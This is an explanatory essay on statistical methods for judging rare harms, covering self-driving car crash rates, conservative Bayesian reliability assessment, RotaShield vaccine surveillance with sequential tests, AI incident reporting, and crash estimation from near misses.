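The death rate can't be inferred from the injury figures, because a car might prevent ordinary collisions and still fail in a rare, deadly situation. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software replacing one of the human drivers. The software avoided 100% of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But records of human drivers' crashes can't include harms that only a driverless car would cause. In one such case, a car from Waymo's former competitor Cruise dragged a pedestrian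 whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. That crash helped end Cruise's driverless programme.

### An independent study and the limits of comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, has checked Waymo's record with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' descriptions of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Comparing raw crash counts would be unfair, because until 2025 companies had to report even trivial contacts, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported.

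The researchers started with 1,692 records, which described 977 separate incidents. Removing cases such as those in car parks or with a human at the wheel left 736, of which they judged 22% possibly reportable. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) lists 64 reportable Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same areas. With 64 crashes, counting error alone gives a range of about 59% to 75% for that reduction. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure.

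Federal records for the period contained no fatal crashes involving the cars studied, and Teoh and colleagues assumed that none had gone unreported, since the press would have noticed one. But a fleet with the national death rate would have about a 58% chance of driving 50 million miles without a death. The study therefore adds very little evidence about fatal crashes, although it adds good evidence about ordinary ones.

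The study's judgements about crashes are independent, but its mileage figures come from Waymo. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Reading every crash description will also become impractical as fleets grow.

Results can depend heavily on the human drivers chosen for comparison. For San Francisco, the institute found 35% fewer reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two studies cover different periods and severities, but part of the gap may come from their different benchmarks. Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and busier areas usually have higher crash rates. The institute's study, by Teoh and colleagues, used the average for the whole urban area.

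Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that adjustment, its 82% reduction would still be about 74%. It makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, so that comparison probably favours the human drivers. But Waymo counts a serious crash only after it has obtained the police report, so its total of three could rise.

The national death rate is an even rougher benchmark. It is too lenient because it includes motorcycles, whose riders die about 20 times as often per mile, and roads that Waymo's cars seldom or never use. But differences in counting also make it too strict. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national total rises by one, but a company would record a fatal crash whichever car it owned. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would therefore probably record more fatal crashes per mile than the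 national death rate suggests.

The 271.3 million miles combine many versions of Waymo's software, in places with little snow. Applying their average rate of harm to the next version or a new city assumes that the rate will stay the same (stationarity). Waymo could analyse each version separately, but would then have fewer harms to count for each one. Waymo relies on other evidence to approve a new version, including tests of its hardware and driving behaviour.

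### Flight software and a billion hours

The problem of combining such evidence with a test record is older than self-driving cars. In the early 1990s, researchers debated how to show that the software controlling an airliner would fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli for the conclusion that demonstrating such reliability is often infeasible.

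A short calculation shows how little a normal test programme adds. Suppose the software fails at an unknown constant rate r, and before testing every value of r seems equally plausible. After t hours without failure, Bayes' theorem gives r the probability density t × exp(−rt). The chance of surviving another s hours is exp(−rs) for any particular r, and averaging this over the density gives

t / (t + s).

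Software that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running that long again without failure. After a thousand hours without failure, its chance of surviving a billion more is only about one in a million. To have a 99% chance of completing a given period without failure, the software must already have run 99 times that long without failure.

Littlewood and Strigini made a broader argument in another 1993 paper. As Strigini recounts it, flying an aircraft before certification adds almost nothing to its assessors' existing confidence that its accident rate is at most one per billion hours. Most of that confidence must come from other evidence, and the two researchers doubted that what was available could justify it.

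### Taking the worst prior that fits

A self-driving car's target is less extreme, and its developers have evidence before road testing begins. They may have verified a simple emergency-stop system, run simulations and studied the record of similar designs. A Bayesian calculation can combine this evidence with the miles driven, but it normally requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every range of possible death rates. Few assessors could justify a complete prior, and with so few harms in the data, an arbitrary choice in it could determine the result.

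*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the part of the prior that the evidence supports. The method then uses whichever complete prior consistent with that statement gives the least confidence in the safety claim.

Suppose the goal is a death rate of at most p, one death per 100 million miles. Before any road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the car's rate is at most ε, one death per billion miles, a tenth of p. The assessor assumes nothing else about how likely different rates are. The car then drives n miles without a death.

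The worst prior puts 90% of belief at ε and the remaining 10% just above p. The 90% must lie between zero and ε, and it gains least from a clean record if it all sits at ε, because a clean record raises the probability of low rates more than that of high ones. The remaining 10% can lie anywhere above ε, but between ε and p it would still satisfy the goal, so the worst prior puts it above p. It sits just above p because a clean record would soon rule out a very dangerous car, while an unsafe car with a rate near p is hardest to distinguish from a safe one.

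This leaves only two possible rates, and Bayes' theorem gives the confidence that the car meets the goal:

confidence = 0.9 × exp(−εn) / [0.9 × exp(−εn) + 0.1 × exp(−pn)].

Setting the confidence to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln[(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.9)] / (p − ε) ≈ 83 million miles.

The zero-failure bound would require 300 million miles for the same goal. The assessor needs only 83 million because they start with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is safe. Over that distance, a car with the rate ε has about a 92% chance of no deaths, and one with a rate just above p has about a 44% chance. A record of no deaths is thus 2.1 times as likely if the car is safe, which raises the odds to 19 to 1 and the assessor's confidence only from 90% to 95%.

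Zhao and colleagues give a similar example in which the goal is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the target is a hundred times lower. The car needs 69 million miles without a death if prior confidence in the target is 90%, but 476 million if it is 10%. Kalra and Paddock's standard calculation requires 275 million, so the method can require more testing as well as less.

With only this partial prior, no number of miles without a death can justify a claim that the death rate is below ε, because the worst prior it allows assigns no probability to rates below ε.

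### The objection to the prior

The obvious objection is that the assessor's initial belief does most of the work. Changing only the prior confidence in the example above gives these mileages:

| Prior confidence in at most one death per billion miles | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 571 million |
| 50% | 327 million |
| 80% | 173 million |
| 90% | 83 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no road testing. The method requires fewer miles than the zero-failure bound only if the assessor starts with more than about 56% confidence.

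Strigini replies that nobody would develop a car without precautions that support some confidence in its safety, so a calculation that leaves them out is less realistic. He also accepts that confidence after testing "depends heavily" on confidence before it. Zhao and colleagues add that every Bayesian calculation depends on a prior. In theirs, the assessor states a belief they can defend and doesn't have to add unsupported detail to complete it.

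This is a good reason to prefer a partial prior to an arbitrary complete one, but it doesn't show what could justify 90% confidence. Driving alone would support a limit of one death per billion miles with that confidence only after 2.3 billion miles without a death. Verifying an emergency-stop system might justify it if the system can prevent almost every fatal error, but simulation can do so only if it includes the situations that kill people on real roads. Littlewood and Strigini's doubts about flight software apply here too. The method requires fewer miles because it relies on other evidence, and someone still has to show that this evidence is good enough.

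The prior also strongly affects how much a death raises the required mileage. Zhao and colleagues set a lower limit on the possible death rate, since even perfect software could not prevent every mechanical failure, and choose one death per million billion miles. With this limit, a single death in the example above raises the requirement from 83 million miles to about 1.7 billion. After a death, the worst prior puts the 90% belief at the lower limit, where a death is almost impossible, so the death counts heavily against the car being safe. If the assessor could justify a lower limit of one death per 10 billion miles, the requirement would be about 540 million miles, about a third as much. Without a death, the choice between these two limits makes almost no difference to the requirement.

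Assessors also cannot use one pessimistic prior for every question. The prior that gives the least confidence that the death rate is below a given limit differs from the one that gives the highest expected death rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the most pessimistic prior for one question to answer another makes the result too optimistic.

### Changed software and incomplete records

Developers regularly update their cars' software, so they need to know how much of the old record applies to the new version. Zhao and colleagues extended the method to this case, and the same calculation applies when a car moves to a new city. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles required in their example. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no more dangerous, the old record applies in full and the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident,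 the new version needs about 19 million clean miles. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, far more than the old version needed.

The assessor cannot avoid the last result by discarding the old record and starting again with 69 million miles, because that figure relied on 90% confidence that the car had reached its target. The assessor has this confidence only in the old version, and has only an 80% belief that the new one is no worse. If the assessor has any initial doubt about this, the safer the old version looks, the more plausible it becomes that the new version is worse. So a very long clean record for the old version can even increase the miles required of the new one.

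Salako and Muhammad asked how likely software is to complete its next tasks without failing, rather than what its failure rate is. Under a prior that treats every failure rate as equally plausible, 4,602 successes in a row give a 99% chance that the next 46 tasks will also succeed. They then kept only three probabilities from that prior: that the failure rate is below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, or higher. Under the worst prior consistent with them, reaching the same 99% requires 46,861 successes, about ten times as many. Most of the apparent evidence in the first calculation therefore came from the prior's shape within those ranges, which an assessor might choose only for convenience.

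*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) extends this analysis to incomplete records. Its example is a harm detector, a monitor that checks a self-driving car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. Some records show only that the monitor failed, not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. As long as the monitor has not failed, this missing detail does not change the number of correct decisions needed for 95% confidence.

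After one failure, it can matter a great deal whether the assessor knows which kind of failure occurred. If not, a finite number of further correct decisions restores the lost confidence. But if the assessor knows that the monitor missed a danger, confidence may never recover. The assessor was 90% confident that the monitor was very reliable, but had no evidence about how its rare failures would divide between misses and false alarms. The worst prior therefore assumes that a very reliable monitor would make only false alarms. Under that prior, a single miss proves that the monitor is not very reliable, and confidence falls permanently to zero.

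This outcome doesn't occur if there is evidence that even a good monitor sometimes produces both misses and false alarms. Recovery can still take about a thousand times as many correct decisions as you would calculate from a record that doesn't distinguish the two, so leaving out the kind of failure makes the monitor look better than the full evidence supports. When the record lacks this detail, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible split between misses and false alarms and using the lowest result.

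These calculations all assume that failures are independent. If the assessor doubts this, the worst case changes, and Salako and Zhao found that a long enough run without failures then lowers confidence. The same happens with the car's monitor in the 2026 paper. A long run without failures may mean that the monitor rarely fails, but it may also mean that failures come in clusters and the car has stayed in easy conditions. The second explanation fits better as the run gets longer, and under the worst prior, confidence that the monitor is reliable enough eventually falls towards zero.

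## Vaccine surveillance: an alarm after a few reported cases

Measuring a death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, but far fewer harms can show that something is wrong. In July 1999, US health authorities suspended an infant vaccine after 15 reports of bowel obstruction.

### The RotaShield reports

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In the late 1990s it killed an estimated 600,000 a year worldwide, though only about 20 a year in the United States. RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine licensed there, reached the market in late 1998. The harm was intussusception, in which one segment of the bowel folds into another and blocks it. It also occurs without any vaccine, in about one in 2,000 to 3,000 infants.

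The trials before licensing had shown signs of a possible problem. *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, a July 1999 report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), reports five cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 controls. Even if the vaccines had no effect, at least five of the six cases would fall in the larger, vaccinated group about 39% of the time. The trials covered several candidate vaccines, and only about 7,000 infants had received RotaShield itself, according to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*. The package insert listed intussusception as a possible side effect. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which collects reports from doctors, manufacturers and families, also added a specific search term for it, according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*.

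The investigation described in *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001) began on 27 May 1999, when VAERS had nine reports. By 7 July it had 15. Twelve of the 15 infants had become ill within a week of a dose, and eight needed surgery, though all recovered. On 16 July, CDC recommended postponing further doses until November.

Fifteen reports were not more than chance would produce. New York hospital records from before the vaccine gave a background rate of 51 cases per 100,000 infants per year, and American infants had received about 1.5 million doses. The number of cases to expect by coincidence in the week after a dose was therefore

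1,500,000 × (7/365) × (51/100,000) ≈ 15,

and only 12 of the reports concerned that week.

CDC acted because it knew many cases never reach VAERS, and because two sources with more complete records also suggested a higher risk after vaccination. At the health provider Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, the rate in the week after a dose was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated infants, after adjustment for age, but this figure was based on a single case. In Minnesota, three infants fell ill within a week of a dose, compared with about 0.5 expected from the New York rate. CDC considered neither result conclusive, but postponing vaccination carried little risk because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, and more data would arrive before then.

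Larger studies confirmed the suspicion. In the two weeks after the first dose, the risk was 20 to 30 times higher than normal, and Murphy and colleagues estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 vaccinated infants. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999. Davis (2013) reports in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* that more than 500,000 infants had received at least one dose. At the estimated rates, the vaccine would have caused roughly 50 to 110 cases among them, several times the 15 reports that led to the suspension.

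### Why a few cases can be enough

The investigators named intussusception in advance, which avoided the false alarms that come from checking many diagnoses. If they had compared 100 unrelated diagnoses with their normal rates, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about five would have looked excessive by chance. But naming one diagnosis in advance would not help them detect kinds of harm that nobody had thought of.

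They also knew the background rate and the approximate number of doses. Together these imply about one coincidental case in the week after every 100,000 doses. If the vaccine were harmless, five cases in that week would have a probability of 0.4%. Without the number of doses, they could not have told whether five cases suggested a dangerous vaccine or were coincidences among a very large number of vaccinated people.

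A trial of a successor vaccine, RotaTeq, shows how much it helps to know when a harm is likely to occur. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes a safety board that reviewed the results after every confirmed case. The board could recommend stopping the trial if the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk, the vaccinated infants' risk divided by the placebo group's, lay entirely above 1. Half the infants received a placebo, so if the vaccine were harmless, each group would have about half the cases in the 42 days after each dose. With no cases in the placebo group, it took at least six among vaccinated infants to meet the condition for stopping.

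Because most of the harm from RotaShield had occurred in the first week after a dose, the board also compared vaccine cases from the first seven days after each dose with placebo cases from all 42 days. If the vaccine were harmless, only about 17% of the cases in this comparison would be vaccine cases, so three vaccine cases and no placebo cases would reach the limit.

Good records can also show when an alarm is probably false. In 2005, a few reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, followed the introduction of a meningitis vaccine. According to Davis, health plans that knew how many of their members had received the vaccine found no increase in risk. The numbers were still small, but officials were reassured enough to continue vaccinating.

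### Testing after every case

Investigators want to check for harm whenever a new case arrives, but each check is another chance to mistake a coincidence for harm. If they repeat an ordinary test with a 5% false alarm rate every week, the chance of at least one false alarm is much higher than 5%. Sequential testing uses a higher threshold, chosen to keep that chance at 5% over the whole surveillance period.

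The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of American health plans that works with the CDC, checks its records weekly in this way. Its researchers first used a test that compares "no extra risk" with a single increase chosen in advance. For one childhood vaccine, the test indicated a doubled risk when set to look for a doubling, but no increase when set to look for a 20% rise. The statistician Martin Kulldorff then developed a version, the maximised sequential probability ratio test, that estimates the increase from the data.

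Suppose we expect m cases by coincidence and observe c. If cases are independent, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly c cases as exp(−m) × m^c / c!. If the vaccine multiplies the risk by R, the expected number becomes Rm. Dividing the second probability by the first gives

exp(m − Rm) × R^c.

This ratio is largest when R = c/m, the increase that fits the data best. Substituting that value and taking the logarithm gives the test statistic:

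log likelihood ratio = m − c + c ln(c/m).

It applies when c is greater than m. Otherwise there is no excess, and the statistic is zero. For five cases against one expected, it is

1 − 5 + 5 ln 5 ≈ 4.05,

so five cases are about 57 times as probable under a fivefold risk as under the normal one.

Whether 4.05 is high enough to raise an alarm depends on how long surveillance will last, because a longer programme has more chances of a false alarm. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) gives exact thresholds. If surveillance ends when the expected number of coincidental cases reaches 20, the threshold is 3.63, and five cases against an expected one raise an alarm. If it continues until that number reaches 200, the threshold is 4.07, and the same five cases fall just short. A single test planned in advance on a large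 sample would have a threshold of only about 1.35.

The standard test can raise an alarm after a single case if that case comes early enough. Kulldorff and Silva recommend requiring at least three to six cases, and suggest four. Ruling out the earliest alarms allows a lower threshold later, with the same overall risk of a false alarm. With a minimum of four, the two thresholds fall to 3.18 and 3.80, and five cases against one are enough in both programmes. The table follows from their thresholds for the shorter programme:

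| Cases observed | Standard test: alarm if fewer than this many were expected | With a minimum of four cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | No alarm |
| 2 | 0.13 | No alarm |
| 3 | 0.37 | No alarm |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 4.0 |

The test gives opposite results for different sources of RotaShield data. The VAERS reports score zero because they include 12 cases, fewer than the 15 expected. Kaiser and Minnesota together had four cases in the week after a dose, compared with about 0.7 expected at the New York rate. Their score is about 3.7, enough for an alarm in the shorter programme. This calculation was made in hindsight, because nobody had planned to pool those two sources or test them this way.

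A later vaccine, Rotarix, produced a clearer excess. Weintraub, Baggs and colleagues (2014), in *Risk of intussusception after monovalent rotavirus vaccination*, found six cases within a week of more than 200,000 doses, when they expected 0.72. The statistic is 7.4, far above any of these thresholds. They estimated about five extra cases per 100,000 vaccinated infants, and said doctors should weigh this risk against the illness the vaccine prevents.

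### What an early alarm costs

Even a good test needs some harms to occur first, and it needs more of them to detect a smaller increase in risk. The first three columns below come from Kulldorff and Silva, for a test that requires at least three cases and ends at 20 expected cases. The last column is an approximation calculated from the others.

| True relative risk | Chance of an alarm | Average number of cases expected by coincidence before the alarm | Approximate number of actual cases |
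|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 6.6 | 14 |
| 3 | Almost 100% | 2.5 | 8 |
| 4 | Almost 100% | 1.4 | 5 |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 0.3 | 3 |

At RotaShield's background rate, detecting a doubled risk in the week after a dose would take almost 700,000 doses on average, and detecting a tenfold risk about 34,000. If the vaccine raised the risk by only 50%, the test would miss the increase about half the time. Some delay is also unavoidable because investigators can't finish counting the cases from a day's vaccinations until the risk period has passed.

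Showing that a vaccine is acceptably safe before its release is slower and more expensive. Heyse and colleagues planned the RotaTeq trial for at least 60,000 infants, among whom they expected only eight cases in the weeks after a dose. The trial's final criterion was that the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk be no higher than 10. With eight cases, the trial could meet this criterion only if at most four were in the vaccinated group. The first 60,000 infants were not enough, so the trial grew to about 70,000, at more than 500 sites in 11 countries.

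In simulations, a harmless vaccine had a 94% chance of passing under the design and a 6% chance of stopping the trial. A vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk had an 85% to 91% chance of stopping it. Vesikari, Matson and colleagues (2006), in *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human–bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine*, reported 12 cases in the vaccine group and 15 in the placebo group within a year of the first dose.

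RotaTeq still carried a small risk. *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* (2014), which covered almost 1.3 million doses, estimated 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 first doses. At that rate, the trial's 34,000 vaccinated infants would have had about half an extra case. Weekly monitoring also missed the risk. In *Real-time surveillance to assess risk of intussusception and other adverse events* (2010), Belongia, Irving and colleagues counted five possible cases after 207,621 doses, when they expected 6.75. About 42% of the doses were first doses, so the vaccine would have added only about 1.3 cases. Surveillance without an alarm, like a record without failures, supports only an upper limit on the risk.

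Stopping a vaccine can also cause harm. After RotaShield was withdrawn, new vaccines took eight more years of research to reach licensing, according to *Rotavirus Vaccines*. In countries where rotavirus killed many children, such a delay could do far more harm than the side effect.

### When reports are missing

*Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) used capture-recapture to estimate how many RotaShield cases VAERS had missed. This method measures what share of the cases found by other studies also appear in VAERS. If the sources are independent, this share estimates how complete VAERS is. The estimate was 47%.

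Even this may overstate what officials could see in time. The study drew on 84 cases in 19 states from December 1998 to June 1999, but on 7 July VAERS had only 15 reports from the whole country. Many of the reports behind the 47% must therefore have arrived after the problem became public.

Suppose that people report a share s of cases and that the vaccine multiplies the risk by R. The number of reports is then s × R times the number of cases expected by coincidence. If the vaccine multiplies the risk by five and people report 20% of cases, the number of reports equals the number of cases expected by coincidence. Giving more doses would not reveal the harm, because the expected number would grow as fast as the number of reports.

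Taking the background rate from the same reporting system solves this problem if s stays constant. The test then only takes longer, because fewer cases are reported. But s can vary a lot. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System* found that VAERS captured 13% of cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, after ordinary flu vaccines, but 76% after the 2009 pandemic flu vaccine. If publicity doubles the reporting rate, a harmless vaccine will appear to have doubled the risk. Over the shorter programme, the test would then raise a false alarm about 94% of the time.

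More complete records can mislead in a similar way. When the Datalink's researchers tested their system on historical data, an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what earlier trials had found. The health plans had probably become better at recording seizures over time, which made the newer vaccine look worse. The researchers got the expected result only after they adjusted for this trend.

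### Reports of harm from AI

An AI developer could apply the same test to its own products. Suppose users of a coding agent normally report one serious data loss per million sessions. If a new version produces five reports in its first million sessions, the statistic is again 4.05. The calculation requires a fixed definition of the harm, a count of sessions and a stable reporting rate, and public records of AI incidents rarely provide any of these.

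Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. By November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting requirements specific to general-purpose AI. Elsewhere, the main records are volunteer databases, which often lack the details needed to learn from an incident. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, describe two that rely on media reports and classify harms differently. In 2023, one listed 547 incidents and the other more than 1,100 incidents and controversies. Neither count is a good measure of how often AI causes harm, because nobody knows how many uses of AI it came from or what share of harms the press reported.

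Reports can sometimes be informative even when the overall rate of harm is unknown. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) uses sequential tests to find groups that a system harms unusually often. The tests compare each group's share of reports with its share of users. Suppose a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of users, and its members report at most 1.25 times as many incidents per actual harm as the average user. Its risk of harm must then be at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

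In tests on vaccine reports and mortgage decisions, the method found groups already known to suffer more harm, using only a fraction of the data behind the original discoveries. It requires the developer or someone else to know who uses the system, and it assumes a limit on over-reporting that can't be checked from the reports alone. It would also miss a fault that harmed every group equally, because the groups' shares of the reports would not change.

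In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026), Gomez, Harré and colleagues examine the rules for deciding which incidents deserve an urgent response. They applied eight criteria of their own to ten incidents and found several weaknesses in existing laws, including a tendency to assess incidents separately. For example, the image generator Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. Assessed separately, each image might count as a moderate harm, even though the combined harm was severe.

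For harms that occur continuously, Gomez and colleagues propose watching for an abnormal change in the rate, much as vaccine surveillance does. They acknowledge that there are few recorded incidents from which to establish a normal rate, and that developers own most of the usage data and have little incentive to report problems. They chose their ten incidents to cover different risks, so the results can't show how often such rules would miss a severe incident.

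A better baseline would not help with harms that are unacceptable even once. As of April 2026, according to Gomez and colleagues, most reporting duties in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 began only after harm had occurred. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights, the files that let others run it, counted as a critical incident only if it led to death, injury or property damage. A developer that discovers a theft, or sees its model help someone build a weapon, may never learn what happened next, or may learn only when it is too late to prevent the harm.

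Gomez and colleagues therefore want such events to trigger an immediate response, even if no harm has followed. They take the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even one case of smallpox. Smallpox no longer circulates, so the expected number of cases is practically zero and a single case is enough for an alarm. The same reasoning can justify acting on one stolen model, but someone has to list model theft as a trigger before it happens.

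## Road crashes estimated from near misses

Rules that treat one smallpox case or one stolen model as an emergency rely on someone's judgement of how badly such events can end. On the roads, researchers can measure how close an event came to harm. Cars nearly collide far more often than they collide, and a camera at an intersection can measure the time gap between them to a fraction of a second. Researchers use the rate at which encounters become rarer as the gap shrinks to estimate how often it will reach zero, meaning a collision, sometimes without using any crash records. This method, *tail extrapolation*, estimates how often extreme events occur from the pattern of less extreme ones. If it works, a few weeks of filming could replace years of counting crashes, or some of the millions of crash-free miles that a self-driving fleet needs.

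### Measuring how close cars came

*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) reviews the measures researchers use to identify near misses. *Time to collision* is the time left before two road users would hit each other if both kept the same speed and direction. For a car closing on the one ahead, it is the distance between them divided by the difference in their speeds. A car 12 metres behind another and travelling 8 metres per second faster has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds, a common threshold for a serious near miss. If the vehicles are turning or crossing, software has to predict their paths and find when their outlines would first overlap.

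*Post-encroachment time* is the time between one road user leaving a patch of road and another entering it. With either measure, a smaller value means a closer encounter, and zero means a crash.

### Two ways to fit the tail

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Analysts put a minus sign in front of each near miss's time, so 0.4 seconds becomes −0.4 and the most dangerous encounters have the largest values. A crash is then a value of zero or more.

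The *block maxima* method divides a recording into equal periods, such as quarter-hours, and keeps the most dangerous encounter from each. For long enough periods, these values approximately follow the generalised extreme value distribution:

P(block maximum at most z) = exp{−[1 + k(z − m)/s]^(−1/k)}.

Here m sets the distribution's position, s its spread and k its shape. The chance of a crash in one period is 1 minus this expression at z = 0, and multiplying that chance by the number of periods in a year gives the expected number of crashes per year.

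The *threshold* method keeps every encounter closer than a chosen limit, so it doesn't discard the second-worst encounter of a bad quarter-hour. The *excess* is the amount by which an encounter passes the limit. For a strict enough limit, the excesses approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess above y) = (1 + ky/s)^(−1/k).

If the limit is 1.5 seconds, a crash corresponds to an excess of 1.5 seconds. The expected number of crashes is the number of near misses multiplied by the probability of an excess that large.

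Both distributions have the same shape k, which largely determines the result of the extrapolation. At k = 0, the second formula becomes exp(−y/s), so each additional s seconds of closeness divides the number of remaining encounters by about 2.7. If k is positive, the number falls more slowly and the excess has no upper limit. If k is negative, the number falls faster and reaches zero at an excess of s/|k|. If that limit is short of a collision, the fitted model implies that crashes are impossible.

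Analysts can use these formulas without knowing the full distribution of encounters. The theorems behind them assume that encounters are independent, that they all come from one distribution, and that its largest values, suitably rescaled, settle into a stable pattern as the sample grows. Real traffic violates the first two assumptions, because short gaps come in clusters and depend on how busy the road is. Songchitruksa and Tarko explain the usual remedies in *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*. Block maxima still follow the same family of distributions if the dependence between encounters fades as the time between them grows. Users of the threshold method often keep only the worst encounter from each cluster. To allow for changing traffic, analysts can let m vary with the number of vehicles or short gaps.

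Both formulas are also approximations that improve as the blocks get longer or the limit gets stricter. A loose limit lets in ordinary driving, which biases the fit, while a strict one leaves few encounters to fit. If the Pareto formula holds beyond some limit, the average excess, s/(1 − k), changes linearly as the limit gets stricter from there. To check a limit, analysts plot the average excess against the limit and look for where the plot becomes straight.

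### What 200 near misses can show

Suppose a camera records 200 near misses under 1.5 seconds, and s is 0.3 seconds. A crash is then an excess of five times s. The prediction depends heavily on k:

| Shape k | Chance that an encounter under 1.5 seconds is a crash | Crashes expected per 200 such encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 3.5 |
| 0 | 0.67% | 1.3 |
| −0.1 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| −0.2 | 0 | None |

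In the last row, the limit s/|k| is exactly 1.5 seconds, so the tail ends just where crashes would begin.

A sample of 200 is barely large enough to distinguish these rows. The standard error of the maximum likelihood estimate of k is about (1 + k)/√n, or 0.07 here, so an estimate of zero has a 95% interval from about −0.14 to 0.14. The estimate of s is uncertain too, although its error tends to offset part of the error in k. Allowing for both, the 95% range for the prediction is roughly 0.2 to 3.4 crashes.

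Measuring the crash rate to within 20% would take 96 crashes. The number of near misses needed for the same precision depends on how much the analyst already knows about the tail. It would take 96 near misses if both s and k were known exactly, about 2,500 if only k were known, and about 7,900 if neither were known. In this example, 96 crashes would occur in the time it takes to record about 14,000 near misses, so extrapolating with neither parameter known saves a little under half the time.

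Using near misses saves more time when crashes are rarer. If s were 0.15 seconds, near misses would reach the same precision about 13 times as fast as crashes. But the crash would then lie ten times s beyond the limit instead of five times, so the prediction would depend even more on the assumption that the tail keeps its shape where there are no data.

### Predictions compared with crash records

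Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, introduced the method to road safety and tested it at intersections with traffic lights in Indiana. They filmed each one for eight hours and measured the post-encroachment times of vehicles crossing at right angles. From each quarter-hour they used up to three of the closest encounters. They dropped four of their original 16 intersections because these had too few short gaps for a reliable fit. The table compares their predictions for the other 12 with four years of daytime right-angle crashes:

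| Recorded crashes | Predicted crashes | Estimated k |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 36 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 387 | −0.11 |
| 7 | 9.6 | −0.05 |
| 7 | 0 | −0.45 |
| 6 | 6.5 | −0.27 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.46 |
| 3 | 1.4 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.83 |
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.23 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.35 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.36 |

Songchitruksa and Tarko report that seven of the 12 predictions fell within the 95% range implied by the crash records. This is a lenient test, because a record of one crash is compatible with a true average from almost zero to 5.6. The correlation between predicted and recorded crashes was 0.93 without the prediction of 387, but it falls to about 0.64 if the intersection with 18 crashes is also left out.

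The prediction of 387 crashes probably came from rush-hour queues that backed up through the intersection and produced many short gaps. The predictions of zero came from the shape parameter, k. At all six intersections with an estimated k below −0.3, the fitted tail ended before the point of collision or became negligible there, so the model predicted practically no crashes, although sixteen had happened at those intersections.

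The estimates of k used only 15 to 96 encounters per intersection, with standard errors of 0.06 to 0.23. At the intersection with three recorded crashes and 1.4 predicted, the 95% interval for the prediction ran from 0 to 44. The intervals were narrowest for some of the worst predictions. At three other intersections, which had recorded one, three and seven crashes, the upper limits were at most 0.002. Songchitruksa and Tarko estimated from simulations that three to six weeks of observation would match the precision of four years of crash counts, but this assumes that the fitted model is right.

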